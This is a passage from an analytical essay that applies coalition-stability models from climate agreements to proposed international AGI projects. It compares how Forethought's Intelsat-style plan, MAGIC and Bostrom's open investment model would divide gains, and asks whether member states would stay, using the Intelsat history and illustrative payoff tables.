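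In Poyago-Theotoky's model, spillovers are large. Outsiders can easily imitate the coalition's innovations and lower their own costs, which makes staying out attractive. The firms' total payoff rises with each new member, but the grand coalition of all firms is not stable, and only a smaller one is. In Yi's model, outsiders learn nothing from the research and have to compete against firms whose costs have fallen. They lose when the coalition grows, and the grand coalition is stable.

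In both models, superadditivity can fail, meaning that those who form a larger coalition can end up worse off in total than if they had not. Members cooperate on research but not on sales. When research makes production cheaper, each member produces more, which intensifies competition among them. In a large coalition, this can outweigh the gains from research.

A joint AGI project would have the same weakness if its members shared research but competed commercially or militarily with the results. Suppose, in the example where an outsider loses 2, that this competition cuts the three states' combined earnings from 8 to 1. The project would be stable, because the three would still need a combined total of only −6 to stay. But the three states would have 2 in total if only two of them cooperated. The third state joins to avoid its loss, but the other two lose more from its entry than it gains,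 so they would refuse it entry if they could.

### What an AGI project would do to outsiders

Safety research is the clearest case of a positive externality. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint AI Safety Project, separate from the body that would give countries access to the most advanced AI. If such a project published its methods, any developer could use them without paying for the research, and everyone would benefit from a lower risk of accidents. The project would therefore resemble a climate agreement, and countries would have the same temptation to let others do the work.

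Leaked or openly published models resemble Poyago-Theotoky's large spillovers, because outsiders get the results for free. But they can harm the countries that receive them. Ho and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use advanced AI to make chemical or cyber weapons for use anywhere. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that openly available models have already spread much of the potential for harm. It proposes that democracies allow only AI services that meet safety standards into their markets. This would penalize staying out, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

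If AGI gives the project's members military dominance, countries outside it lose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to control the world, if progress is fast and sustained and the project does not depend on others. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly expects the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI does most AI research. In the coalition model, fear of being dominated would make countries eager to join. But the model allows outsiders only to join or stay out, and Forethought points out that they might instead steal the AI models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. Countries that the project refused to admit might have no peaceful way to avoid losing.

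The commercial effects could well be positive. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) predicts that AGI will be used mainly for commercial purposes. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the same group, notes that the companies developing general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains. Competition between several AI companies selling similar products might push prices down, and most of the factories and other resources that would make AI useful are outside the United States. Much of the economic gain could then go to countries that did not develop the AI.

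That argument relies on competition between AI companies, which a joint project might end. Forethought wants its ideal project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI development, so that it can slow down when necessary. A monopoly could charge outsiders high prices or refuse to serve them. So a project without competitors that keeps its models secret would probably leave outsiders worse off, while one that publishes safety research and sells access cheaply could leave them better off.

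Members can partly choose the externality. Forethought recommends giving non-members large benefits so that they have less reason to steal or attack. But if a state that left would get the same benefits, each member would need more to stay. In the three-state example, each extra unit for an outsider adds 3 units to the total the members need to stay. A project could avoid this by offering the benefits only to countries that had never been members, but then it would have less to offer a former member that might attack.

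An AGI project would probably help some outsiders and hurt others, so the theorems for purely positive or purely negative externalities would not apply to it. Members could end up worse off than with no project, and the grand coalition might not be stable. The transfer scheme could still keep members from leaving any coalition with enough to share, because that result does not depend on the sign of the externality.

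### Where the comparison with climate agreements breaks down

Far fewer countries can build AGI than can cut emissions. Roussel and colleagues model only two states on the grounds that computing power and talent are so concentrated. Belfield thought in 2024 that regulators could focus on five to ten companies, and some steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers. If only two or three states could build AGI, the usual limit of three members for a stable coalition would hardly matter. But each member that left would take a large part of the project's resources with it, so the assumption that the others would carry on is less plausible.

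In the climate examples, one country that gained a great deal from abatement could pay many others to help. In an AGI project, the dominant state might instead be the one that others have to pay, because it could do so well alone. Middle powers such as Japan, India and the European Union have weaker alternatives to joining. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, they hope to gain an advantage in chips, energy or talent, but it is unclear whether they can become independent of Washington and Beijing.

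The other two members may still have some influence over the dominant state, since it needs chips and chip-making machines from abroad. If losing these supplies would cut the dominant state's payoff outside the project from 7 to 4, the other two could share up to 4 instead of 1. If the dominant state believes a threat to withhold supplies, the threat can therefore change how the gains are divided without any payment.

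Payoffs could also change much faster than in climate policy. In STACO, the best time to renegotiate was after 30 years. In AI, a lead of a few months could change what a state would get by leaving. If the leader's outside payoff rose from 7 to 9, it would exceed the total payoff of the project. To keep the leader in, the other two would then have to accept a joint loss of 1, which they would do only if they expected to lose more outside.

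Members could agree on a formula instead of fixed payments, but they would have to keep estimating what each could get by leaving, and the information they need may be secret. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also warns that countries inside an agreement could secretly support their own superintelligence projects, and the coalition model leaves out such cheating.

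States would also have to promise shares before they knew whether there would be anything to divide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that promising early could help at first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. But once either had superintelligence, it would have no incentive to share.

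In a climate agreement, members can exchange payments and abatement year by year, so neither side has to trust the other for long. In an AGI project, most of the gains might come at the end, when one state might be able to take them all. In the example where outsiders lose 2, an equal share of 2⅔ is enough to get every state to sign. But if the finished AGI is in one member's data centres and that state could keep 7 by seizing it, the same share is no longer enough to deter it.

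The most serious difference is that a state leaving a joint AGI project can take knowledge with it. A country that leaves a climate agreement gets the same payoff as if it had never joined. The proofs for the almost ideal sharing scheme rely on this equality, because they use the same payoff to decide whether a member wants to leave and whether an outsider wants to join.

Suppose that a state which never joins loses 2, but one that joins and then leaves takes away knowledge worth 5, for a payoff of 3. The three members together need 9 to stay and have only 8, so transfers cannot keep them all in. An outsider would still want to join, since an equal share of 2⅔ is better than a loss of 2. Once in, it would do even better by leaving with what it had learned. The scheme therefore no longer guarantees that a stable coalition exists. In this example, transfers can keep all three states in only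 if the knowledge each could take away is worth no more than 4⅔.

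## How proposed AGI projects would share gains, and whether members would stay

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the ownership, votes and profits of a joint AGI project. The terms of the three plans compared here show what a state would give up if it left, and whether the project could offer it more if its prospects outside the project improved. None of the three comes from a government, and none estimates what a member would get by leaving.

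The most detailed plan is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". It is modeled on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought does not currently plan to take this work further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory and a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting governments and individuals around the world buy shares.

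### The terms of the three plans

| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nine founding states; other countries and very large companies can buy in | Any country that signs | Anyone who buys shares |
| Votes | In proportion to equity, but only for countries | No formula | Depend on the class of share |
| Gains | 52% to the United States, 15% to the other founders, 10% to countries in good standing, 23% for sale | "Equitable" division among signatories | In proportion to shares |
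| Rival development | Needs the project's approval above 10²⁷ computing operations | Illegal above about 10²⁴ operations | Legal unless governments decide otherwise |
| Outsiders | Benefits if they train no frontier models, otherwise no AI trade | No share of the gains and no advanced chips | Can buy shares |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Sell the shares |

The other founders in Forethought's plan are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China and Taiwan could buy in later.

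With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought all the shares for sale, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could reach two thirds alone. It would still need enough founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the same note omits that requirement.

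Countries in good standing receive 10 per cent of the profits for free, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. This is the plan's main transfer of money between states, and it goes from investors to countries that give up frontier development. The paying shareholders cover all the costs in return for the other 90 per cent. If they split the costs in proportion to their shares, a trillion-dollar training run would cost the United States about $578 billion and the other eight founders $167 billion between them.

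Bostrom's plan has no such transfer. In his illustration, a share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes, depending on its class, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the classes with more votes. Each country's holding would have a limit, perhaps 20 per cent.

### How Intelsat divided its shares, and whether members stayed

Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, according to ITSO, the intergovernmental body that succeeded it. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions required another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States needed some European support. On some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after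 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

A permanent treaty replaced these interim terms in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The text published by the Government of Malta set each member's investment share equal to its share of all members' use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. Members whose share had risen paid those whose share had fallen, and a member could avoid an increase if others were willing to take on the extra share.

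Members could easily leave Intelsat, with three months' notice, although a departing member still had to help pay for commitments made before then. It lost its vote and the return on future investment, but it could keep using the satellites, because the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) set the same charges for every user. Members could also build rival satellites without leaving. They had to consult Intelsat first, but it could only make recommendations.

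Even so, the United Nations record, which runs to 1981, lists only one withdrawal, by the Republic of China (Taiwan) in 1976. The People's Republic joined the next year, so the reason was probably diplomatic recognition and not the financial terms. More than thirty states ratified the treaty or joined between 1973 and 1980.

This is weak evidence that the sharing rule kept members in, because members could compete with Intelsat without leaving. By the 1980s, Intelsat faced competition from regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat. Outsiders could also use Intelsat while supporting a competitor. The Soviet Union had launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but *Soviet Space Cooperation* describes the country in the 1980s as a user of Intelsat that owned no share and sent observers to meetings.

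Intelsat lost the support of developed countries before it lost its members. Competition in rich countries pushed its prices down, and because it had to charge all countries equally, poorer countries with fewer alternatives got the lower prices too. Forethought gives this as one reason developed countries stopped supporting the system, along with the end of the Cold War. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. ITSO still has members worldwide, but they pay nothing, so their staying doesn't test a sharing rule either.

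### What a state would lose by leaving

A state that left Intelsat for AGI would lose its influence over the project and its right to buy frontier chips. But it could still qualify as a country in good standing, because Forethought's criteria do not exclude former members. To qualify, it would have to get permission before any large training run and not attack members. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI models, trade in AI products, some of the free equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

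The draft treaty does not specify what would happen to the equity a departing member had bought. If the state could keep it, leaving would cost it little money, and it would not have to invest in later training runs. If the project refunded the purchase price, the state would give up future profits. But investors pay all the costs and receive only 90 per cent of the returns, so the state would do better with a refund if the project returned less than about 1.11 dollars per dollar invested.

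The remaining members could make leaving less attractive by voting that the former member was not in good standing. But they would then lose their trade with the former member, which would have less to lose from training its own models or helping a rival. Carrying out the threat could therefore hurt the remaining members too, as could carrying out Chander and Tulkens's threat to end a climate agreement.

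The United States is a special case because half the project's computing power would be on its territory. To stop it from seizing the project, Forethought proposes that the leaders of every founding state have access to switches that can disable the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures would reduce what the United States could gain by leaving, but they would give its allies a new way to disrupt the project. The draft does not require a departing founder to hand back its part. If four of the nine left with theirs, the other five could not unlock the models.

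Under MAGIC, a state that left would lose its share of the benefits and its access to advanced chips, but it would still be safer as long as the other signatories kept the moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific breakthroughs, such as new medicines, which the project could share with another member at almost no cost. But for the same reason, former members might be able to copy many of them.

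MAGIC does more to address the risk that a departing state could take valuable knowledge with it, which transfers cannot always solve. Many signatories would take part in the moratorium without access to the most sensitive research. Researchers would work in separate groups and sign contracts that barred them from similar projects after they left. But the plan has no formula for who pays the costs or what an "equitable" share is, so nobody can tell whether each member would get at least its free-rider payoff. Hausenloy and colleagues also deliberately leave political feasibility aside.

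In Bostrom's plan, a state that wants to leave sells its shares. If the market price reflects the expected profits, the state does about as well by selling as by holding, so the shares give it no extra reason to stay. The plan would reward cooperation only if the company sold shares to some states below market value, or reserved the extra votes for countries that accepted limits on their own AI development.

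The host country would also gain from Bostrom's plan without buying any shares, because it would collect most of the tax on profits. At an illustrative tax rate of 20 per cent, the host would receive a fifth of the profits, while a foreign country that had paid for the maximum 20 per cent holding would receive only 16 per cent of the pre-tax profits. Bostrom acknowledges that this would give other countries a reason to prefer an Intelsat arrangement.

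A country could own shares and still run a competing AGI project. Bostrom accepts that a stake in an American company would not be enough to make rivals abandon their own projects. He expects it to make those projects somewhat less urgent at best, unless the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

### How bans and outside benefits change the price of membership

In Forethought's plan, the benefits for outsiders increase how much members must receive to stay, while the restrictions on outside development reduce it.

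The effect differs between states because a departing state can either develop its own AI and lose the benefits, or give up development and keep them. Its free-rider payoff is the better of the two. A state that could build AGI alone would probably do better by developing its own, so a ban affects its decision and modest benefits do not. A ban makes little difference to a state that could never build AGI, and the benefits largely determine what it needs in order to stay.

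Suppose a project of one leader and two allies is worth 8, as in the earlier three-state example. If the leader and the two allies together split the 8 in the ratio of 52 to 15, as the founders do in Forethought's plan, the leader would get 6.2 and each ally 0.9. The table compares this fixed split with transfers that depend on what each state could get outside the project. The payoffs are invented, and "ban" covers every measure that makes development outside the project harder.

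| Policy | Leader's outside payoff | Each ally's outside payoff | Total needed to stay | With the fixed split | With tailored transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, no benefits | 7 | −2 | 3 | Leader leaves | All stay |
| Ban, no benefits | 5 | −2 | 1 | All stay | All stay |
| Ban, small benefits | 5 | 1 | 7 | Allies leave | All stay |
| Ban, larger benefits | 5 | 2 | 9 | Allies leave | Not enough to share |
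| Stronger ban, larger benefits | 3 | 2 | 7 | Allies leave | All stay |

While all three states are members, the project doesn't have to provide any of the benefits it promises to outsiders, but the promise still raises what each ally needs to stay. Each extra unit promised adds 2 units to the total needed to keep all three states in, one for each ally. The amount the leader needs doesn't change until the promised benefits exceed what it could get from its own project.

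The last two rows show that a stronger ban can make up for more generous benefits. When the leader's outside payoff falls from 5 to 3, the members need 2 less in total to stay, and the coalition can be stable again. But this works only if the leader passes some of the 8 on to its allies. Under the fixed split, the leader would keep 6.2, more than twice its outside payoff, and both allies would leave.

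Shares based on investment therefore fail in the same way as the conventional keys in the climate models, because they ignore what a member could get elsewhere. The Netherlands supplies machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace, and Forethought suggests that countries in its position could threaten to supply China instead. If China offered the Netherlands a better deal, the formula would not raise the Dutch share.

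### Whether benefits for outsiders are worth the cost

Forethought wants to share benefits with outsiders mainly for security, to make theft, racing and attacks less tempting, but it also considers sharing fairer. Bostrom argues that the chance to invest in an AGI company could keep foreign powers from "desperate acts of sabotage" and give influential people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company.

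The security argument is strongest for the few outsiders that could cause serious harm. A project might reasonably offer them more to join if that would avoid a war or a reckless race. But the free equity in Forethought's plan would mostly go to other countries. If every UN member state were in good standing, India and China would each receive about 0.9 per cent, since each has 17 to 18 per cent of the world's population. A country with an advanced AI industry would get roughly the same as one with a similar population but no such industry. The sovereignty promise and access to AI models might matter more to China than the equity, but only if it trusted the members to keep their word once they had AGI.

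Population shares are easier to defend as fair. Selling shares favours the rich, though Bostrom argues that his plan would still be more equal than a project owned by the United States alone. He compares them by Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. It is about 0.96 for a national project, even if all Americans have equal stakes, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

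Larger gains from AGI would make agreement easier only if states value each additional unit less than the last, or if they cannot get a similar amount outside the project. Forethought argues that larger gains do make agreement easier, because even a small fraction would be worth a great deal. In the climate algebra, however, multiplying everyone's benefits raises the gains from leaving by the same factor. Bostrom gives an extreme example in which one owner gets a thousand galaxies and another gets ten solar systems, and both have more than enough for their own needs. But he also notes that many people and governments care about their position relative to others, and for them a small share of a huge gain could still be a defeat.

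Forethought would let the members revise the terms, with a permanent agreement due by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. The United States accepted a similar promise in 1964, when everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it gave up votes in 1973. AGI might instead increase the American lead, in which case the United States could demand a larger share at the renegotiation and its allies would have less to gain by leaving.
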